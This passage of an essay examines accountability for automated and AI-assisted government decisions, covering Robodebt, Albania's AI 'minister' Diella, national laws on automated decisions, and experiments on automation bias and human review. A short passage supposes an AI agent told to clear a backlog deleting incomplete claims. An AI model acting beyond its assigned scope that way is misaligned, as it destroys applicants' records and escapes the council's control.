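A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in July 2023. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) says that Human Services had evidence against the method from the beginning. Its own 2014 analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand.

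In the same year a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 Social Services told Human Services that the plan needed new legislation. Human Services responded by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from its brief to the minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister. The version he signed in February still included the advice that the plan needed legislation. In March the proposal went to the Cabinet committee that approves spending. It did not explicitly mention averaging, and it included a statement that the way officials assessed income would not change.

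The Royal Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell described her silence as an oversight. The Commission also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the advice on legislation had changed. It rejected his evidence that officials had told him this use of averaging was an established practice.

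Junior staff could see the problem as well. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017, without effect. That month the acting head of the department asked for legal advice on averaging, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell had stopped work on it. Both departments then deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme.

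After public criticism in early 2017, the government added a manual step before each averaged debt calculation. This returned a person to the process but kept the unlawful method. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged a A$40,000 debt in court. A government solicitor advised that the scheme was probably unlawful, and the department dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the scheme then continued for months.

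None of this fits Matthias's gap. The software did little more than simple arithmetic, and the department's own figures had shown beforehand that it would produce wrong debts. There were also plenty of forums. The Royal Commission criticised four bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, for failing to hinder the scheme.

### Who paid and who faced consequences

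The government issued unlawful debts to 416,000 people, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt a 'stain on Australia's soul'*. It had to repay A$751 million to at least 381,000 of them and cancel debts worth A$1.76 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 without explaining the higher figure. Several people accused of owing money under the scheme died by suicide, and relatives of at least two of them named the scheme as a factor.

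A court approved a class action settlement in June 2021. Progress in Political Economy reports that it included A$112 million on top of the refunds, or about A$300 for each of the 373,000 people who received a refund. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. All of this came from public funds, so taxpayers, including the victims, paid for the officials' mistakes.

Individual consequences for robodebt came late and were light. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, but it could penalise only those still in government jobs. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the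 NACC explained this by saying it had no power to impose sanctions.

NACC later reversed this decision and published its findings in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* states that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC referred neither of them to prosecutors because key admissions to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

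The other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the findings clear him of misleading Cabinet. The two inquiries examined different questions, since a minister can fail to make an obvious check without being corrupt. But it took more than ten years to establish even this much about who was responsible.

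Australia refunded Robodebt's victims and gave the public a detailed explanation, but hardly anyone lost anything for having approved or defended the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them about automation. It recommended that departments explain in plain language how they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

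Another recommendation would require officials to attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation to the version that goes to Cabinet ministers. Ministers could not then easily claim later that they hadn't been told. This change has nothing to do with software, but it might have stopped Robodebt at the start.

### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania seemed to go much further than Australia in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would free public procurement from corruption. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. It now had an avatar in traditional Albanian dress, and within days it addressed parliament by video.

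Diella, Albania's virtual minister, has less legal standing than its title suggests. Albania's constitution allows only people who are eligible for parliament to become ministers, which rules out software. The presidential decree on the new government made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so in law Diella is closer to a project he manages than to a member of his cabinet. The opposition still called the arrangement unconstitutional. Under Albanian procurement law, the public body that buys the goods or services awards the contract, and its officials sign it. A company that loses a tender unfairly can therefore challenge that body, and parliament can question Rama about the system.

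On paper, this is better than making Diella a real minister, because a named person who can lose office answers for it. But Rama can't check every tender, and officials who rely on Diella's assessments could become the crumple zone. They could also use Diella as an excuse, telling a losing bidder that the system had decided. Diella's video address gave parliament information, but accountability in Bovens's sense requires parliament to question the people who choose Diella's criteria and maintain its software.

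That software came from AKSHI, the state agency for digital services, which also runs large tenders of its own. In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated allegations that they had rigged tenders.

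## Decisions the law keeps for people, and whether people then decide

Under Albania's constitution, software cannot be a minister. Other laws reserve particular kinds of decisions for people, and they define those kinds very differently.

### Discretion

German law comes closest to the common proposal. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows an authority to issue an administrative act, such as a permit or a bill, entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is the freedom to choose among lawful outcomes, and a margin of assessment is the freedom to decide whether a vague legal term fits the facts, as when an examiner grades an essay.

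If the town's bylaw pays £20,000 to every owner whose house lies below a marked line, software could issue the payments. If the bylaw also says the council "may" pay more in cases of hardship, a person has to decide those cases. That division seems right, but it gives a council that wants to automate everything a reason to delete the hardship clause.

Most German states have adopted the same rule, as Guckelberger notes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024). Tax and social security law are looser and permit full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Officials in both fields deal with huge numbers of routine decisions, so the strict rule covers less of government than it seems to.

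According to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, the lower house of Austria's parliament voted in September 2026 to let authorities issue fully automatic decisions even in cases that involve discretion, with notices that no longer name a responsible official. The upper house still had to agree, which the newspaper called a formality. OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026) reports the government's assurances that ministers will list the eligible areas by regulation and include only mass decisions, such as those on uniform grant applications, not individual building permits. The government also says authorities must test the system, keep checking it and be able to intervene at any time.

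Anyone who objects to an automatic decision within two weeks cancels it and gets a new one from a person (OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). This is a strong remedy for those who use it. But if the town's software wrongly refused six families and only two objected in time, no person would review the other four cases, and those families might be the least able to understand the refusal letter.

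### Significant effects on a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a different test. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It makes exceptions for certain contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. A fixed fine for late payment leaves no room for discretion, but it has a legal effect, so Article 22 covers it.

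In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise two organisations could split the work and leave the applicant unprotected. The ruling complicates delegating analysis, because analysis can legally count as a decision if the people who receive it nearly always follow it.

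Britain inherited Article 22 and has since relaxed it. The old version largely prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, according to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. Since 5 February 2026 the law has mostly allowed them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new Article 22C, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, requires an organisation to tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

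Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the bill would remove most people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, see a wider trend since 2024 towards softer regulation in the United States, the EU and China. But the EU, unlike Britain, has kept its restrictions on fully automated hiring, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026).

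A decision in Britain now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The data protection regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains that for involvement to be meaningful, a trained person with the authority to change the outcome should consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect. They should do this in every case, so spot checks are not enough, and neither is designing the system. By this standard, the 208 decisions a day that the housing officer signs unread are solely automated.

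*Humans in the lead* (2026), by LOTI and Shoosmiths, points out that human review has two legal roles. It determines whether a decision is solely automated and, if so, is one of the safeguards people can claim. An authority that gives its reviewers just enough time for their review to count therefore avoids all of Article 22C's requirements, including the duty to tell people about the automated decision.

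The draft guidance also excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. This exclusion is sensible for payment cards, but it might also cover the relocation office's two-call rule, which could cause night workers to lose their places.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if no person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an officer had a reject button but never used it, the decisions would presumably still not count as entirely automated. For other organisations, ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation.

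### Authority, thought and oversight

American federal law requires federal employees to perform any "inherently governmental function", meaning one closely tied to the public interest. Under the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, this includes exercising discretion in applying government authority and making value judgements in decisions for the government. It normally excludes gathering information and advising officials. The Act was written to limit outsourcing to contractors, but its wording almost exactly matches the common proposal to delegate analysis to AI and leave judgement to people. It is unclear how the Act applies to software that an agency runs itself, because officials could say that they still perform the function and merely use a tool.

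In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. A tax official had entered details into a computer, which produced a letter offering to settle a debt for about A$839,000, including interest. The official never read the wording. After Pintarich paid, the tax office said it had not agreed to waive the rest of the interest. The majority sided with the tax office because they found that nobody had concluded that Pintarich should be let off the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology.

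The requirement for human thought did not protect Pintarich, who could not hold the tax office to its own letter because no official had thought about the interest he owed. Many Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's.

The EU's AI Act regulates the oversight of a system rather than the decision itself. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. These systems include many that assess eligibility for public benefits. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, with some exceptions. Recital 61 adds that AI may support judges but final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts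 interpret a law but are not binding.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law took effect in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as benefits and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The table applies each test to three decisions in the invented town, as if that country's law governed it.

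| Test | Software pays from a fixed scale | An officer signs a refusal unread | The council votes for retreat after reading an AI brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: discretion | Lawful if a legal provision allows it | Unclear, since a person issues it in form only | Does not apply |
| UK: significant effect on a person | May escape as a rule that people set | Safeguards apply | Does not apply |
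| US: governmental function | Contractors could probably do it | Reserved for officials if it takes discretion | Advice is open to others, the vote is not |
| Australia: mental process | Perhaps no decision, unless a statute says otherwise | Doubtful | A decision |
| EU AI Act: oversight | Does not apply if people wrote all the rules | The officer must be able to refuse | Probably does not apply |

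These laws do the least about the largest value choice, which is in the last column. Data protection law doesn't cover the vote because it applies to decisions about individuals, and the vote concerns the whole town. The American test reserves the vote for officials but does not limit how much an AI brief can influence them.

### AI-assisted decisions and the duty to inquire

Article 22C does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an older British rule can help in such cases. The rule requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock stated it in the 1970s, in a dispute between the education secretary and the council of Tameside, near Manchester. The newly elected council wanted to keep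 its grammar schools, and the secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could do so without their help.

Huq would extend this duty to inquire beyond the facts of the case to the AI system itself. An official who relies heavily on a recommendation should find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. How much the official must do would depend on the statute and on how much they rely on the output. For example, if the relocation software's supplier had tested it only on homeowners, the council would have to ask how it performs on tenants before using its recommendations to refuse tenants' claims.

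The duty applies more widely than data protection law, because it covers decisions that affect a whole town. The Court of Appeal held in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information. German law mostly rules out full automation of discretionary decisions, while on Huq's argument British officials could use AI for such decisions but would have to know more about it.

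The standard is low, though, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether that is enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is sufficient, because an authority that relies substantially on AI may act irrationally if it knows nothing about the system's reliability. Courts applying that standard would intervene if a council had asked nothing about reliability, but might not if it had asked for an error rate, received a vague answer and used the system anyway. The duty to inquire also concerns the facts behind a decision, so a council could satisfy it and still adopt the software's weighting of deaths against homes without noticing.

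The safeguards for solely automated decisions would not have helped the Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters who were banned from a football match in Birmingham in November 2025, because people made that decision. The ban was based partly on a West Midlands Police dossier. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* reports that the dossier mentioned an earlier match against West Ham United that never took place. Microsoft's Copilot had invented it. An official inquiry exposed the error, and the chief constable retired after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

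Few people will have an inquiry investigate their case. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, summarise a parliamentary committee's warning that people may not know AI influenced a decision about them, which makes the decision harder to challenge. People could find out from public registers, but Mark and Morison report that only 5% of the AI systems identified in the Dutch government appear in the government's register.

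### What advice does to the person deciding

The common proposal assumes that people who receive better facts will apply the same values to them. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in an experiment published in 2021. They asked 2,140 members of the public to imagine deciding either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Some participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant would offend or fail to appear in court, or that the borrower would default.

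The estimates changed both how much risk people thought there was and how much weight they gave it. In the bail cases, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious, which cut the aid they granted by 8.3%. These changes counteracted the potential benefit of more accurate predictions. The algorithm was supposed to improve p, the probability in the earlier formula, but it also altered w, the worth.

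Suppose a councillor would accept 45 displacements per death averted. The switching rate between the wall and retreat is 50, so she should vote for the wall. If a screen that prominently displays predicted deaths raises the number she would accept to 55, she will vote for retreat. Every figure on the screen could be correct, and she might sincerely say that the decision was hers. Green and Chen's experiment shows that a factual input can change a value choice, but the participants were not officials and their answers had no real consequences, so the size of the effect in government is uncertain.

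More recent experiments have tested advice that is biased or wrong. In a study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people chose among job applicants with help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, they chose applicants of different races equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI, access to advice from a language model that they were free to ignore. Doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice scored 73.3% on diagnosis, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

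Wrong advice can mislead experienced specialists too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%.

Officials do not always defer more to a machine than to a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found that they did not generally follow the algorithm more. The study took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of an algorithm, and this may have made civil servants unusually wary. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic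 risk recommendations did not make real cash bail decisions more accurate. Leaving those decisions to the risk score or to a language model would have made them worse.

Override rates in routine use are often very low. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories of assistance, and clerks changed the result in fewer than one case in 100. Spanish police used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further domestic violence, and they kept its rating in about 95% of cases. Low rates suggest rubber-stamping but don't prove it, because a careful reviewer would also rarely overrule an accurate system. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many of the system's mistakes the reviewers corrected, and that figure is missing.

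In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, so the policies give false reassurance and make flawed systems look legitimate. Promising human review that doesn't work can leave the public less protected than promising none, because an agency can use the promise to justify a doubtful system. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to obtain democratic approval.

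Private employers have similar problems. British regulators spoke to more than 30 of them about automated hiring tools, and A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that employers often relied on these tools without effective human oversight.

### When human review makes decisions worse

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems, and the two together. Margondai and colleagues report that, in these experiments, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Working together improved on people's performance by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's language models, and results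 varied greatly, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

A trial with the language model GPT-4 had a similar result. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access to it could get better answers than their own but often did not use them. Reviewers can evidently fail by trusting a system too little as well as too much.

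Simple arithmetic explains why the same reviewer can improve one system and harm another. Suppose she corrects 60% of the relocation software's mistakes but also overturns 4% of its correct decisions. Here is what happens to 1,000 claims:

| Software's accuracy | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 92.4% |
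| 95% | 30 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 94.2% |

Her review helps only if the software is wrong in more than 6.25% of cases, so the more accurate the software is, the more accurate she must be to improve on it. This count gives wrongly paid and wrongly refused claims equal weight. If the council cares more about wrongful refusals, it can let her reverse only refusals. She will then pay some ineligible households, but she can no longer refuse an eligible household that the software approved.

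Human overrides can also introduce bias. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. Alex Albright had earlier found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones.

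In other cases, human review has helped. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They had talked to the callers and could read the case files, so they had information that the score did not reflect. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary lacks that information.

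Like the Better Decision Argument, this counter-case applies to claims with a correct answer, not to the choice between the wall and retreat.

### Which designs help

One common suggestion is to have people decide before they see the advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and they took no longer. In a trial with 70 American clinicians, Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) found that diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the clinicians saw a language model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than clinicians using ordinary reference tools, whose accuracy was 75%.

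For factual questions, then, deciding first makes people more independent but doesn't clearly make them more accurate. The case for deciding first is stronger for value choices, where independence is the aim. Before reading the brief, each councillor could write down how many displacements she would accept to prevent one death, then explain any later change. A good argument might change her number, but the change would at least be visible.

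There is less evidence about presenting options without a recommendation. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) had people make nutrition choices with simulated AI help. People who received a recommendation with an explanation made better choices but learned nothing, even when they had chosen first. Those who saw only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion made better choices and also learned. The town could likewise ask for the effects of each plan without a ranking. Each councillor should see the plans in a different order, because the order may influence their choice even without a ranking.

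Showing the switching rate would make the trade-off explicit and might counteract a screen that draws attention only to deaths, though this is an inference from Green and Chen's result. But a councillor who reads that the preferred plan changes at 50 displacements per death may start to think of 50 as the normal rate. Asking for her own rate before showing the figure would reduce this risk.

Checking the housing officer's 240 decisions at 15 minutes each would take 60 hours, a day's work for seven or eight people. Without those people, the honest course is to label most of the decisions automated and give applicants the safeguards that follow. But time alone doesn't make reviewers think. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that making participants wait for the advice, request it or decide first reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations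 did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that staff may press managers to remove them.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that incentives matter as well as time. If an officer must write a justification for every override but none for an approval, approving is easier. A council could require a sentence of reasons in both cases or in neither.

More transparency is only a partial answer. In a three-study programme that combined simulations with data from 557 organisational decision-makers, Margondai and colleagues found that transparency features helped people judge when to trust a system but also made some users feel less autonomous, depending on their personality.

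The most useful check may be to plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch, as Margondai and colleagues recommend. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. If the town plants 20 wrong refusals in a month and its officers correct six, their detection rate is 30%, whatever their overall override rate. The council should also plant correct decisions that look odd, to see how often officers overturn them, and should remove all the planted cases before sending any letters.

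Planted errors can't test a value judgement, such as how to weigh deaths against homes, because it has no factually correct answer. For the council's vote, an auditor could instead hold a rehearsal in which some councillors get the same facts presented differently, for example in another order. If support for retreat differs between the two groups, the presentation is affecting the vote.

### Loss of skill

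Human review works only while reviewers can still recognise a mistake, and relying on software may weaken that ability. The best-known recent evidence is a colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which compared procedures that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began to use it routinely. The share in which they found a type of precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. However, only 19 doctors took part, the patients differed between the two periods, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues seem right to treat the study as a first, contested sign of lost skill.

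Older and more specific evidence comes from aviation, where pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A housing officer needs similar skills to notice that a plausible refusal is wrong. Calculators give some reason for optimism, because large reviews of classroom studies found that they improved students' mathematical skills. Language models may have a different effect because they can write the whole argument as well as do the sums, but nobody has yet shown that this causes lasting harm.

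Margondai and colleagues distinguish the skill of checking an output from the ability to set goals, and think that only checking obviously fades without practice. If every debate began with a recommended plan, a councillor would still care about her neighbours but could get worse at turning that concern into a defensible choice, though this is a conjecture.

Airlines deal with the problem by scheduling practice in manual flying. The town could similarly have officers decide one relocation claim in ten without seeing the software's answer. This would take time and might lead to more mistakes, which applicants could appeal. It would also let the council regularly compare its officers' decisions with the software's and learn whether human review is still improving the outcomes.

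## AI compared to an instrument of perception and to an executive function

Supporters of the common proposal usually compare AI to a telescope, which shows people things they could not otherwise see, or to the brain's executive functions, the mental processes that keep a person's actions in line with their goals. The two comparisons support different divisions of work, because a telescope only provides information, while executive functions include much of what the proposal reserves for people.

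### A telescope for large patterns

The hope for such an instrument dates back to at least 1677, when the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz predicted that a notation for calculating with concepts would help the mind far more than lenses had helped the eye.

In the invented town, 23 of the 4,000 submissions mention foul smells after rain, a gurgling toilet or water coming up through the floor. If ten officers split the reading, each sees two or three such remarks among 400 submissions and doesn't notice a pattern. A language model that processes all 4,000 could group the remarks despite their different wording and report that all 23 come from streets above one buried culvert. The pattern was already in the submissions, and an engineer can lift a manhole cover to confirm it without relying on the software.

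If AI always worked like this, the council could safely delegate observation to it. People would still choose where to point the instrument, interpret the image and decide whether to repair the culvert. They would remain responsible for the result, as users of other instruments do. They might even need more expertise than before. The newsletter writer kenhowarth986513 calls AI an "intelliscope" in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Scope Temptation* and points out that the telescope made astronomy more demanding.

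A blog post titled *AI* contrasts using AI like a telescope with using it like an autopilot. It accepts autonomous control for simple tasks and perhaps for complicated ones. For complex problems, it proposes using AI to shape how people frame their decisions by finding patterns they can't perceive. That influence goes beyond giving people facts. In Green and Chen's experiment, a risk estimate also changed how much weight people gave to risk.

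### How instruments earn trust

People trust a river gauge partly because they know how it works. The water lifts a float, and the float moves a pointer. They have also calibrated it by comparing the pointer with a marked pole in the river and correcting any difference. They can check it against a second gauge too, if the two are independent. If each gauge is wrong 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are wrong only 1% of the time. If they share a design fault, both may be wrong 10% of the time. Two language models that learned from much the same text are closer to two gauges with a shared fault.

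The mechanism is the hardest of these to establish for AI. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher Paul Humphreys discussed computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for anyone to follow. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is correct. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss replied in 2009 that simulations don't require a new theory of knowledge, because people can still interpret both the equations and the method of solving them. An engineer who can't follow a river simulation step by step still knows which laws of water flow it uses and when they apply.

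Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes instruments that exploit a physical process from those that carry out a procedure with known principles. A Geiger counter is the first kind, since it detects the charge produced when radiation knocks electrons loose in a gas. A simulation is the second kind. Duede argues that a trained deep learning network, the kind of system behind language models, is neither. Its output comes from a calculation rather than a physical process that ties it to the world, and although anyone can inspect the numbers in that calculation, nobody can state the general rules they amount to.

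Even if a camera physically links a network to the river, the network may have learned to judge the water level from the darkness of the sky, which usually goes with high water. It would then fail when a flood arrives from upstream on a sunny day.

A good record of accuracy can't fully make up for this. Duede notes that networks that score equally well on test data can behave very differently in use. Rare events also make test results misleading. For example, a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 74% chance of being absent from 30 years of records. A network could score perfectly on those records without being tested on the kind of flood the town wants a wall for. A simulation could fail in such a flood too, but engineers could at least reason from the laws of water flow.

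Duede still thinks scientists can have good grounds for relying on deep learning, perhaps from experiments on the networks. He also accepts that opacity doesn't matter where people can verify the output independently, as the engineer can at the culvert.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that telescopes also needed theory and trust. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Astronomers also needed theory to interpret what they saw. In 1610 Galileo took Saturn for three bodies in a row, and almost 50 years passed before Christiaan Huygens published the explanation, a ring around the planet.

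This reply shows that opacity alone is no reason to reject an instrument. But early users could check a telescope by pointing it at a distant church tower and then walking over to look. A successful test on the tower was good evidence that the telescope would also show the moon accurately, because a lens bends light from both in the same way. If a language model correctly summarises 500 letters about parking, that is much weaker evidence that it will correctly summarise 4,000 submissions on relocation, because nobody knows whether the same learned rules will work for both.

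### Instruments that learn

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes how the choice of examples partly determines what a learned instrument measures, because the instrument derives its rule for turning data into measurements from those examples. Early telescopes did not have this problem, since a conventional instrument measures a quantity that somebody has defined beforehand.

A council might use a program trained on past insurance payouts to estimate flood damage from photographs. Many tenants had no insurance for their belongings, so the program underestimates the damage to rented flats. If the council calibrates it against further payouts, the figures will match closely, because the program accurately estimates what insurers pay. But the council wants to know what residents lose. A surveyor who trained at an insurance company might make the same mistake, but the council could ask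 her what she counts as damage.

Repeating the measurement may not reveal the problem. Žliobaitė points out that supposedly identical systems can differ in their training data or updates. Two councils that get different results may therefore be unable to tell whether the damage differs or only the software. Tools that explain individual outputs might show that the program focused on a wet carpet, but not that payouts were the wrong thing to train it on.

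She also warns about confidence scores, which can combine different sources of doubt in a single number. A score of 70% might mean that the photograph is blurred, or that the program was trained on few houses of that type. A better photograph would help only with the blur. An official who accepts every estimate above 90% has let the score replace their judgement about whether the program suits the purpose.

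### Speech, borrowed text and action

The user of a gauge has to interpret its reading. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, notes that someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally concludes only that it is about five to two. A chatbot produces finished sentences, often including a recommendation, that the reader can believe as she would believe a friend. Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by how the reader treats the output. She treats the chatbot as a witness if she takes its output at face value and as an instrument if she interprets it, so the same chatbot can be a witness for one official and an instrument for another.

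A reader who can tell true statements from false ones can learn from an unreliable source. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's statements that are true, and *b* the probability that the reader classifies a statement correctly, whether it is true or false. The probability that a statement she believes is true is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

In Iizuka's example, 60% of the statements are true (*a*) and the reader judges 90% of statements correctly (*b*). Out of 100 statements, she believes 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so about 93% of what she believes is true. If she can only guess, *b* is 50% and the figure falls to 60%. An engineer who checks claims about pumps may be close to 90% accuracy, while a councillor who reads summaries of strangers' letters may be closer to guessing. Iizuka adds that people tend to see human traits in chatbots, which could make them look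 for the wrong signs of error. For example, they may listen for hesitation, which is a useful warning in a human witness, even though a chatbot's false sentences can be as fluent as its true ones.

Another difference is that much of what AI reveals is earlier human writing, whereas a telescope reveals planets that nobody made. kenhowarth986513 observes that reprocessing this writing sometimes produces real insight and sometimes only polished repetition. If the town asks whether relocation damages communities, the answer may reflect how often people have written that it does. Twenty reports that all repeat one old study are only one piece of evidence, but an AI summary could present them as a consensus.

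A telescope also stays where people point it, while AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can act beyond their assigned scope. An agent told to clear a backlog of relocation claims might, for example, delete the incomplete ones. Calibration does not address this risk, because an agent can be accurate and still do something nobody asked for. A council that uses agents has to restrict which files, accounts and networks they can reach.

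### Executive functions

Executive functions direct action towards a goal, which governments often do badly. They forget promises, continue failing schemes and let one department undo another's work. In the most ambitious version of this comparison, AI could give a government the self-control it lacks. For example, a system that tracked all the council's commitments could warn the housing office before it sold land that relocated families will need.

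Psychologists use the term "executive function" for a group of related abilities. Akira Miyake and colleagues (2000) gave 137 students nine tasks that tested three of them: inhibiting a habitual response, switching between tasks, and updating working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. The abilities correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.63, which suggests they are related but distinct. Adele Diamond (2013) treats much the same three as the core executive functions and describes reasoning and planning as built on them. A supplier that claimed to provide "executive function" would therefore have to show how well its system performed each of these abilities.

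| Ability | What a system could do for the town | What would require setting priorities |
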